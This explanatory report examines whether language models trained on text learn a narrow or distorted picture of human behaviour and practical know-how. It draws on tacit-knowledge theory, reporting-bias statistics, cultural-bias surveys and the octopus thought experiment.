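# Why AI systems trained on internet text may have a narrow and distorted model of human behaviour and everyday practical knowledge

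## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and they are the core of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their abilities are uneven. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs over the proof's 17 million lines and found every step valid. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and given it many examples of the house style. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that the model produced a cluttered chart, while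 a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

One explanation for contrasts like this is that the models learn from text, and people write down some kinds of knowledge more than others. Mathematicians write down their theorems, but office workers write down rather little of what they know about their work, such as how much a reader will take in from one chart, which client hates the telephone, or when a draft is good enough to send. They learn these things by working beside other people. In this report, "unwritten knowledge" means anything people know and use but seldom put into text, whether or not they could. If the explanation is right, a system that learns about people from their writing would learn the facts but not much of the know-how. The explanation is plausible and popular, but it is hard to test as people usually state it because it combines several claims.

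### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text from books, articles and web pages, and gives a probability to every word that might come next. A training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. The penalty is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Repeating this process over trillions of words produces a base model, which will continue any text a user gives it. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares the result to a phone's predictive text carried on for paragraphs.

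The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. So pretraining pushes a model to match what people write, and to match what people do only as far as their writing reflects it.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rank competing ones. The developer trains a scoring model on the rankings, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. This process adds human judgement that was not scraped from the web. Collins cites a report in *Time* that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematical problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement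 attributes that model's abilities to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Current systems also learn from images.

"Trained on internet text" is therefore only partly true of the systems in use in late 2026. Their later training may weaken the argument by filling gaps that text left, or strengthen it by making their abilities uneven in new ways, since a program can check a proof but has no comparable way to check the tact of an email.

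### The argument in four links

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. (Omission) People leave out of their writing much of what they know and do, and misrepresent some of the rest.
2. (Non-recovery) A model that learns from this writing cannot fully recover what is missing.
3. (Profile) The model's abilities are therefore savant-like: very high in some areas, and weak at things most people find easy.
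4. (Work) This profile limits what the model can do in an office.

The conclusion depends on all four links. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

The claim's safest premise is that text omits much of what people do and know. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a simple sum about coins requires an understanding of giving. If Ann gives Bob a coin, Bob has it and Ann no longer does. This is so obvious to everyone past early childhood that people solving the sum do not notice they are using it. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. To refute the premise, someone would have to sample what people do and take for granted in, say, a working week, and find most of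 it in manuals, forums, novels and transcripts, in roughly its true proportions.

The claim depends mostly on non-recovery, which has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that no amount of text would be enough. In an older essay for the OECD, Ernest Davis wrote that it was unclear whether any quantity of text, or any advance in learning technology, could make up for the lack of experience of the world. The computer scientist Peter Denning goes further in a 2026 book, holding that a computer cannot fully represent bodily, social and cultural knowledge. Avi Blizovsky (2026), who presents the book in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, rightly calls this a thesis and not an experimental finding.

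The weak version is only that today's models have not recovered what is missing. Ordinary testing can refute it by showing that models consistently match ordinary adults on new questions about things people rarely state. The same result would refute the strong version only if the model had learned from text alone, since otherwise it might have learned what was missing from images or raters. Failures by current systems do not support the strong version.

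The third link makes a causal claim with the word "therefore", but uneven abilities might have other causes, such as poor vision, slips that accumulate over a long task, or rewards that reach only the tasks a program can check. Two kinds of finding would count against the link. Models might improve at what they do badly until there is no savant-like profile left to explain. Or the profile might persist but not match the text, with models doing badly at things people write about at length and well at things they hardly mention. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematicians write down their work more fully than almost anyone and machines can check it. Success in mathematics therefore fits an explanation based on text and one based on rewards equally well. Williams suggests only as a possibility that models will go on solving the hardest mathematical problems while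 struggling to plan a wedding.

The fourth link at least starts from an observed result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The link attributes this shortfall to gaps in what the systems know. It would fail if systems did ordinary office work to a professional standard despite those gaps. It would also fail if they fell short for more mundane reasons, such as nobody supplying the right file or the system misreading a figure in a screenshot. A useful experiment would be to write down everything colleagues tell a newcomer in the first month and give it to the system. If the work then met the standard, the system had lacked local information, which human newcomers also lack when they start.

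### Polanyi, and three kinds of tacit knowledge

The first two links have a long history in philosophy. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the name tacit knowledge to what people know and use without stating, and sometimes cannot state. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. Polanyi argued that people attend to a whole by relying on details they do not attend to, and that their performance breaks down if they turn their attention to those details.

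He applied the point to recognising faces and diagnosing disease as well as to bodily skill. The British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. Medical students read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

Polanyi made two concessions that matter for machines. He allowed that motion studies might one day reveal how a cyclist balances. A person's knowledge can therefore be tacit even if others could describe it. He also held that teaching a skill works only if the pupil's own effort bridges the gap between what the teacher says and what the pupil must do, so a successful pupil discovers something the teacher could not tell. Neither point settles whether a network with enough examples could bridge the same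 gap.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided Polanyi's notion of tacit knowledge into three kinds. One is relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. His standard case is the TEA laser, an early gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and Collins and Thorne (2026) retell it in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. Their lasers had a chance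 of working, whether or not they understood why the length mattered. People wrote the reason down only later. An office example is a shared drive with two client lists, where everyone except the new employee knows that the one marked "final" is out of date.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical know-how, such as how to balance on a bicycle or touch-type. Many fast typists could not fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. This kind of knowledge hardly matters to the argument about office work, since software can enter text without fingers, but it would matter for a robot plumber.

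Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Balancing the bicycle is somatic, but riding it through traffic draws on collective knowledge of what other road users expect. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, notes that Collins sees individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge. In an office, it includes knowing how blunt a reminder to a late-paying client can be, and how that changes when the client has just lost a parent. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

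He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee", and he says he is not making a prediction. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone trying to learn them. This makes the argument harder to test, because a failed task doesn't show which kind was missing. The remedies also differ, since a short memo fixes the problem with the client list but does very little for tact.

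The publisher's summary of the 2010 book gives the rules of language as its example of collective knowledge, the kind that belongs to society, yet language models have learned those rules very well from text. Collins explains this by saying that nearly everyone who writes on the internet writes fluently, so the most common patterns are the correct ones. If he is right, models can learn some collective knowledge from text, depending on which parts of it leave a consistent trace in what people write.

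### What Collins now says about language models

Collins's 2024 objection concerns socialisation, the process by which people come to share a society's knowledge. A child learns speech and the beginnings of a moral sense at home, learns written language at school, and may later join a specialist group with its own language. Families and research groups both restrict what they let in, and Collins thinks this is why they work. A language model is instead "born into a body of text". It starts with written language, partway through the school stage, and takes in the output of every group at once. Fringe and settled opinions then differ only in how often they appear, which is a poor guide to their standing in society. The objection does not depend on whether the model is conscious. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family, and concludes that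 this child would form no stable picture of the world either. He describes human ratings in post-training, which come after the model has learned from text, as "retrospective socialisation".

The paper's argument is better than its evidence. Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, and it credited him with six books. One did not seem to exist, and two were other authors' books under altered titles. A referee could not reproduce the mistake with a later version of ChatGPT.

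In 2026, Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne add another example. Collins had once asked physicists who search for gravitational waves about a paper by a university physicist that attacked their method of detection. The paper looked professional, but they ignored it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the style was subtly off. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking within small, closed groups, which models cannot join. They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources. This concession seems larger than they allow, because an obscure journal, an author's thin record and circular citations are all facts about the published literature, which is what a model has most of.

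Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment in April 2025, using the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In Collins and Thorne's version, the contestants were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they kept wondered whether a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case the contestant has a better chance by keeping the first box. The contrast is striking, but it rests on one puzzle and on models that are now a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them for giving no explanation.

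They expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it in print. That expectation makes the theory hard to refute, because failure counts as evidence of the gap, while later success counts only as evidence that people have since written down the answer.

Collins and Thorne hold that models seem to get cleverer only because humans do, and that they match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought. The case of the Riemann hypothesis now counts against this, since people had written about the problem for 167 years and nobody had published a proof for a model to absorb. The paper does allow that machines may contribute at the research front of fields whose procedures nobody disputes, and machine-checked mathematics is plausibly one of those. The surviving claim is narrower and concerns knowledge whose standards rest on a group's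 shifting judgement. A good deal of office work is closer to that than number theory is.

### The view that text contains the unstated

Opponents of the argument can accept that writers leave out much everyday knowledge but argue that a model can still recover it from what they do write. If Ann gives away a coin in a story, the writer rarely states that she no longer has it, but she doesn't spend it on the next page. A network trained to predict that page will do better if it has some equivalent of the rule that people can't spend what they have given away, so training pushes it toward one even though no sentence states the rule. A model might learn social norms in the same way. Hardly anyone writes that people should speak quietly at a funeral, but in novels the mourners murmur, and a man who shouts draws stares.

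Collins's own research programme provides some of the support. It holds that in some senses "language contains practice", so an outsider who spends long enough talking with a group can pass for a member under questioning. Collins, who is not a physicist, twice passed convincingly as a gravitational-wave physicist. But he had spent decades talking with the physicists, while a model learns mostly from their writing.

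Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that models' internal representations of the world increasingly correspond to people's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes and rejects this claim in *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be* (2025). His examples, such as a muddled list of Canadian prime ministers from GPT-5, are out of date, but his distinction between saying what a person would say and doing what a person would do still applies. A model might correctly describe how to behave towards a grieving client and still send the standard payment reminder, because nothing in the task indicated that grief was relevant.

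## What does written text leave out, and what does it exaggerate?

People leave much of what they know out of their writing for the reader's sake. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation cooperate by following unstated rules, or maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. So a writer who says that Ann gave Bob a coin doesn't add that Ann no longer has it. People who follow this rule say least about what they all know best. They also prefer to talk about what is interesting, so they are less likely to mention an uneventful commute.

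*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses word counts to show that how often people write about something can be a poor guide to how often it happens. Researchers at the time were building programs that gathered general knowledge by counting how often a claim appeared in text, on the assumption that writers mention common things often. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against a Google collection of word counts covering about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000 times. The clearest example is "inhaled", which appeared 985,000 times, against 169,000 for "exhaled", because we already know that people breathe out as often as they breathe in. But people also inhale smoke and drugs, and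 those occasions are worth writing about.

For travel, mentions on the web can be compared with accident data. In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes, yet the web collection contained 269,000 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes. That is fewer than three mentions for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough, since people on the web also write about other countries and other years, but no obvious correction would close a gap of more than two thousandfold.

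Word counts are an imperfect measure of how often events happen. One notorious murder can fill thousands of pages, and novelists kill many of their characters. Gordon and Van Durme claimed only to show that the bias exists, because measuring its full extent would require knowing how often every kind of event happens. They also thought surprise explained only part of the bias. Reporters covering a forest fire mention the burnt homes but seldom the dead chipmunks, and an unusual scratch on someone's arm goes unrecorded because it doesn't matter to anyone. People hardly ever state some facts, such as that a person can't grab what is out of reach.

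### The arithmetic of a skewed record

The effect of reporting bias on a body of text can be written as a short formula. Let p be the true frequency of a property, and let m be the chance that a writer mentions the property when it is present. Then, for any property i:

share of i in text = (pᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ (p₁ × m₁ + p₂ × m₂ + … )

The sum on the right runs over all the competing properties, including i. Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow, 8% are green and 2% are brown. Suppose also that writers mention the colour of a yellow banana 0.1% of the time, a green one 2% of the time and a brown one 3% of the time.

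| Colour | True frequency | Chance of mention | Mentions per 10,000 bananas | Share in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 29% |
| Green | 8% | 2% | 16 | 52% |
| Brown | 2% | 3% | 6 | 19% |

Someone who had never seen a banana and relied on these mentions would think most bananas were green. Reading more wouldn't help, because ten times as many bananas would produce 90, 160 and 60 mentions, in the same proportions. The reader also couldn't work out the true proportions from the colour counts alone, because the counts would be the same in a world where 52% of bananas were green and writers were equally likely to mention a banana's colour whatever it was. The reader would need other evidence, such as seeing some bananas or finding indirect clues in the text, like advice to wait until the green has gone.

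Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, so a base model that fills the gap in "a ___ banana" with "green" more often than "yellow" is doing what it was trained to do. The error is in treating its answer as a fact about bananas.

The formula also separates two faults that discussions of training data often confuse. If m is zero for some property, the text omits it, however common it is in life, and a model has nothing to learn from. If m is above zero but differs from one property to the next, the text distorts their proportions, and a model that learns well will learn the wrong ones. Fixing an omission requires a new record, made by asking people or watching them, while fixing a distortion requires correcting the weights, using measurements of the true frequencies. More text of the same kind adds examples of things that writers seldom mention, which is useful if the model had too few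 to learn from, but it doesn't correct the proportions. It can be hard to tell from a model's answers which fault is to blame, since a model with no relevant data will usually still produce a fluent guess.

### Colours, captions and what people write when asked

Writers tend to leave out an object's colour when readers can assume it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of word counts from books. They also asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with the text. Writers gave a colour in about 6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars. The maxim of quantity predicts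 this difference, because readers already assume that a carrot is orange but can't guess the colour of a shirt.

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 language models from around 2019, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, all trained only on text. They gave each model sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 11 colours. The models' colour rankings scored about 0.63 for agreement with the book counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 for agreement with the people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour, where the text was most misleading. CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and captions, recovered the colours better once the researchers had trained a small add-on to extract them.

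These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they did establish that the bias can pass from text into a model. The crowdworkers' ratings are a slightly odd standard of truth, since workers ticked an average of about six colours for each object, and lemons were rated only 73% yellow. Paik and colleagues also concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model, but an experiment on 14 small models could not show that, because it left open whether larger ones overcome the bias.

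Newer evidence comes from people describing photographs, and it concerns omission more than distortion. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that a fan who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that 37 people are standing behind a field. They searched LAION, a collection of some two billion image captions from the web, for words about position, number, time and absence, and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. By their estimate, 0.1% of the captions described where one thing was in relation to another, 0.1% mentioned what was absent or not the case, 0.2% placed the scene before or after something, and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

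To test the cause, the researchers paid participants to write captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions behind COCO, an older and widely used set of captions, two captions in 100 contained a negation and two mentioned time. When the researchers asked specifically for such details, the figures rose to 52 and 44. The comparison for time is not entirely fair, because the COCO instructions rule out describing the past or future. But two other sets of instructions, which asked for counts and positions, yielded only one caption about time between them. The result for negation seems solid. People could describe what was missing from a picture, but hardly ever did so unless asked.

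Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't. Kamath and colleagues also found that asking for one kind of detail didn't bring out the others, and that making people write longer captions mostly produced more of what they already tended to mention. So writing more does not by itself fill the gaps. Someone has to know what is missing to ask for it, which is hard when everyone takes it for granted.

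### Talk, and the traces of quarrels

What gets recorded also depends on the setting in which people use language, and they mostly use it to talk. In *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay first published in *The Guardian*, Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer (2026) argue that language models have very little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up the vast majority of speech. Some developers use dialogue from films and television, but scriptwriters wrote it, and they favour certain situations. According to the essay, police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time television. At least one start-up has offered to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but Schneier and Palmer expect that doing this on a large scale would raise serious privacy concerns.

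*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to think that people say different things aloud than they write down, so the missing speech matters. It contrasts conversation with static text, meaning documents such as news articles and encyclopedia entries written for a general audience. In conversation, a listener frowns or asks a question, and the speaker tries again. Static text lacks this feedback, so a model can't learn from it which sentences readers understood. Static text also seldom shows why a writer chose these words over others. If someone asks where Taylor lives and the answer is "somewhere in the U.S.", the listener infers from the lack of a more precise answer that the speaker either doesn't know or doesn't want to say.

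Writers also tend to follow one main character and leave other people's thoughts undescribed. Sap and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, did 5 to 15 percentage points better on questions about the main person in a short scene than on questions about anyone else. Given a scene in which Aubrey was babysitting Tracy's children to earn extra money, it predicted that Tracy, rather than Aubrey, would want to save up for a holiday. The scores are long out of date, and the explanation was speculative even at the time. A good deal of web text also isn't static in their sense, since forum threads are full of people misunderstanding one another and trying again. But the threads leave out pauses, tone of voice and facial expressions. In a meeting, these often show what colleagues think of a proposal, while the minutes will record only that the team discussed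 it.

Schneier and Palmer cite a chatbot's behaviour as evidence. When they typed "I hate Beth!", ChatGPT affirmed the feeling, offered to listen and asked what was going on, at greater length than anyone would in person. This is poor evidence about the training text, because few people write like that on the internet. The response looks more like a product of post-training.

Their second criticism is that models learn from people at their cruellest. They write that people are more vicious online than face to face and call this effect well documented, though they cite no study of it. They add that flame wars leave a permanent written record, while people often make up by phone or in person. If two colleagues fall out by email ten times in a year, then make up nine times over coffee and once by email, their email archive holds ten quarrels and one reconciliation, even if neither is ruder in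 writing than in speech. A model trained on that archive would have far more material on how colleagues fall out than on how they make up.

It is unclear how much this affects current systems. Developers try to counter hostile text, for example by having toxic snippets labelled in Kenya, and Schneier and Palmer accept that chatbots don't imitate online aggression. They maintain that it still shapes the answers because models avoid it so rigidly, but they offer no measurement of this. Filtering may well correct part of the distortion by removing insults, but it can't supply the reconciliations that written text leaves out.

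### Whose lives the text records

Historians have long had to rely on records written by a few people. Schneier and Palmer note that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and that his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". A reader who counted words would conclude that Romans in general cared a great deal about the republic, even though much of the evidence comes from Cicero.

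People who write on the web are not a fair sample of humanity. Atari, Xue and colleagues note in *Which Humans?* that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate, to use the internet and to write where AI companies can easily collect the text. Psychologists call the over-represented populations WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. To test whether models share this skew, Atari and colleagues put the questions of the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as trust, religion, family and politics, to one of OpenAI's GPT models when GPT-4 was the newest. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan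 and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

Their main test used a measure of cultural distance called the cultural fixation index. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that the index adapts a measure from genetics, which compares the frequencies of gene variants in two populations with those expected if everybody mixed freely. The cultural version uses beliefs and habits instead of genes. In its simplest form, it is the share of all disagreement that lies between two populations rather than within them. Suppose 80% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% do in another country of the same size. Two people picked at random from the first country will differ 32% of the time, and two from the second 48% of the time, which averages 40%. Two people picked from the combined population will differ 48% of the time. The index for this statement is (48 − 40) ÷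 48, or about 0.17. Researchers combine many survey questions in this way to measure each country's distance from the United States. According to *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, the result can in theory range from 0, for the United States itself, to 1.

For each nation, Atari and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers tracked the average human answers across all the questions. They then compared this resemblance with cultural distance from the United States for the 49 nations with both figures. The correlation was −0.70, so the model tended to resemble people less in more culturally distant nations.

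This correlation is a little less impressive than it appears, because the distances also come from the World Values Survey. If a model answers like an American, its resemblance to other nations is bound to fall as their answers to the same survey diverge from American ones, so the correlation adds little evidence that the model answers like an American. Two other results are more independent. Resemblance also correlated with national income per head and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, at 0.85 in each case. In a different task, the model had to pick the two of three things that belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD populations tend to pair things by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair them by use (hair and shampoo). The model's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

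Atari and colleagues asked a language model to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits and pursuits, as people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies do. People in much of the world would more often name a family tie or a social role. Most people are not WEIRD, so the model was wrong about the average person, and in the direction one would expect given who writes on the web.

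This does not prove that the writers caused the lean, because the model had also been through post-training, where the raters and the company's own rules could have pushed it the same way. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models and found that the lean was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and weakest in BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on text in dozens of languages. That fits the idea that the training text causes the lean, though BLOOM's later training also differed from that of OpenAI's models. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" still give answers that group with those of Catholic Europe.

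Here too, the remedy depends on the problem. If Pakistani authors are underrepresented online relative to Pakistan's population, a developer can give their text more weight. But reweighting can't add the perspectives of people who don't write online at all, and what their neighbours and governments write about them is no substitute.

### Finished work without the working

Most published writing leaves out the process that produced it, including earlier drafts and the comments that led the writer to abandon them. Researchers have measured this best in science, because they can sometimes find out what authors left out. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects the evidence. Psychologists compared ordinary papers in their field with registered reports, which a journal promises to publish before anyone knows how the experiment will turn out. Positive results made up 96% of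 the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Another study followed up experiments funded by the American government and found that about two-thirds of those with null results had never been written up.

If 44% were the true rate of success, the formula for reporting bias implies that a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one for positive results to make up 96% of papers. That ratio probably overstates how many negative results go unpublished, because psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and some researchers turn a negative result into a positive one in ordinary papers by reanalysing the data. But even a much smaller ratio would make experiments look far more successful to journal readers than they usually are.

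Lee argues that experienced scientists know experiments fail more often than journals suggest, because they have seen their own and their colleagues' experiments fail, and that they pass this knowledge on to students in conversation. A language model trained on the journals without those conversations would overrate a new experiment's chances of success. Lee proposes testing this by describing completed clinical trials to models and asking them to predict the outcomes, but had not run the test, and says the paper is an argument, not a demonstration. Here omission leads to distortion, because leaving out unpublished failures makes the success rate in the remaining record too high.

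Mathematics provides more direct evidence that the missing steps matter to a model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes a search of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages for signs of people working through a problem, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. People generally post the version of a solution that worked, and both behaviours were infrequent even in this text, which developers had gathered to teach models to reason.

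The researchers then tested whether this made a difference. They sorted documents into one set that contained checking and backtracking and another that had very little of either, and used a language model to rewrite both in the same format. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle in which the player has to reach a target by arithmetic. The copy trained on checking and backtracking improved a great deal, to about the level of a rival model that had shown these habits from the start, while the other copy improved little. The two sets were equal in size and format, so the behaviour itself is the most likely explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so it can't strengthen these habits in a model that never shows them.

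Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, similarly treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, and try to restore the missing thought. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage of some mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the pages with these additions. That model scored 25.4% on a standard set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the pages alone.

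Not all of that gain comes from restoring what writers left out. A version of the small model that learned from step-by-step paraphrases scored 19.4%, so much of the gain came from rewriting the pages in a more explicit style. A stronger model had written the training text, which may also have contributed. Ruan and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that a small model could improve over three rounds on thoughts it had written itself. A follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), found that inserting such reasoning into documents improved a model's predictions of new text more than simple rephrasing did. The inserted thoughts are guesses, but they may be good enough to learn from even if they don't match what any author thought.

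There seems to be no comparable experiment on office work, where the gap between product and process is probably wider. A mathematician's discarded approach can often be reconstructed from the problem, but nobody could tell from a published chart that the first version had six colours, that the finance director couldn't read it on a phone, and that the designer has used three colours ever since. Programming is the main exception among desk jobs, because programmers keep public histories of their changes, with the mistakes, reviewers' objections and corrections in order, and developers of language models can train on them. For most other office work, the equivalent record is private or was never made, because the correction took place at somebody's desk.

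## How much unstated knowledge can a model recover from text?

Gaps in the written record matter only if a model can't fill them from the rest of what people write. Arguments that it can't fill them usually start with a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as the marks, sounds or bytes of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to convey about something outside language. Understanding means working out the intention from the expression, but a learner given only expressions never sees the intentions behind them.

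In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands message each other by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict how the second islander will reply to the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then the first islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" to any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which the second islander often said in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases the first islander, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated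 the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

They hold that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise an infinite number of replies. Similarly, they argue that a model that had read every Java program on GitHub, but had never seen what any program did when it ran, could not be expected to run one.

Bender and Koller discuss a weakness in the Java example. Programmers publish tests alongside their programs, and a test states what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. Training penalises a code-predicting network for getting the expected output wrong, even if nobody has told it what a test is, and so pushes it towards working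 out what the program does.

Ordinary English has rough equivalents of these tests, such as reports from people who tried a recipe that a cook posted. The octopus overheard two people, while a language model's training text includes many accounts of meeting bears, some by people who handled it well. Bender and Koller would reply that all of this is still form, and by their definition it is. But a model might never connect the word "coconut" to a coconut and still have learned that coconuts are hard and heavy enough to hurt someone, which is what the islander needs to know. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* leaves open whether human concepts need grounding, a link between words and perception or action, and proposes looking for measurable differences between what systems learn with and without it. The quality of a model's answers is also what matters in office work.

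The octopus argument is also limited to systems trained on text alone. Bender and Koller say that a system might learn meaning from text paired with photographs, or from examples that people have labelled, and assistants in 2026 have been trained on both. The argument therefore supports the strong version of non-recovery, that no amount of text alone would be enough, but it is weak evidence of what current systems lack.

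### Why nobody has to mention the tuba

Researchers long assumed that common sense would be hard for machines because people don't write it down. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, give the example that a tuba is usually too big to fit in a backpack. They had just set a record on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles meant to require common sense. In one puzzle, a man never comes to the speaker's home, but the speaker always goes to his house, because the ___ is smaller. The answer is "home". Guessing would get 50% of the puzzles right. Their model, a version of Google's T5, got 61% without practice on such puzzles and 85% after training on the largest training set. Lin and colleagues thought that either the puzzles still contained accidental clues or the model had made some real progress. They also wondered whether someone had in fact written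 about trying to fit a tuba into a backpack.

A model could learn that tubas don't fit in backpacks even if no sentence in its training text mentioned both objects. Some sentences will describe a tuba case filling the boot of a car, or a small child disappearing behind the instrument. Others will describe someone taking a book or a lunch box out of a backpack. Each of these sentences is slightly more likely if tubas are too big for backpacks than if they fit, say 1.5 times as likely. If the sentences are independent, the ratios multiply, so 20 of them would take a reader from even odds to about 3,300 to 1 (1.5²⁰) that a tuba doesn't fit.

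Training pushes a network to use this evidence because doing so improves its predictions, even though it gets no direct reward for knowing about tubas. For example, a story might say that Mia normally cycles to school with her things in a backpack, but today she has to bring her tuba, so her father ___ her. A network that has learned nothing about size might give "drove" a probability of 0.2, while one that has learned roughly how big a tuba is might give it 0.6. Learning the size would then reduce the penalty on that word from 1.61 to 0.51.

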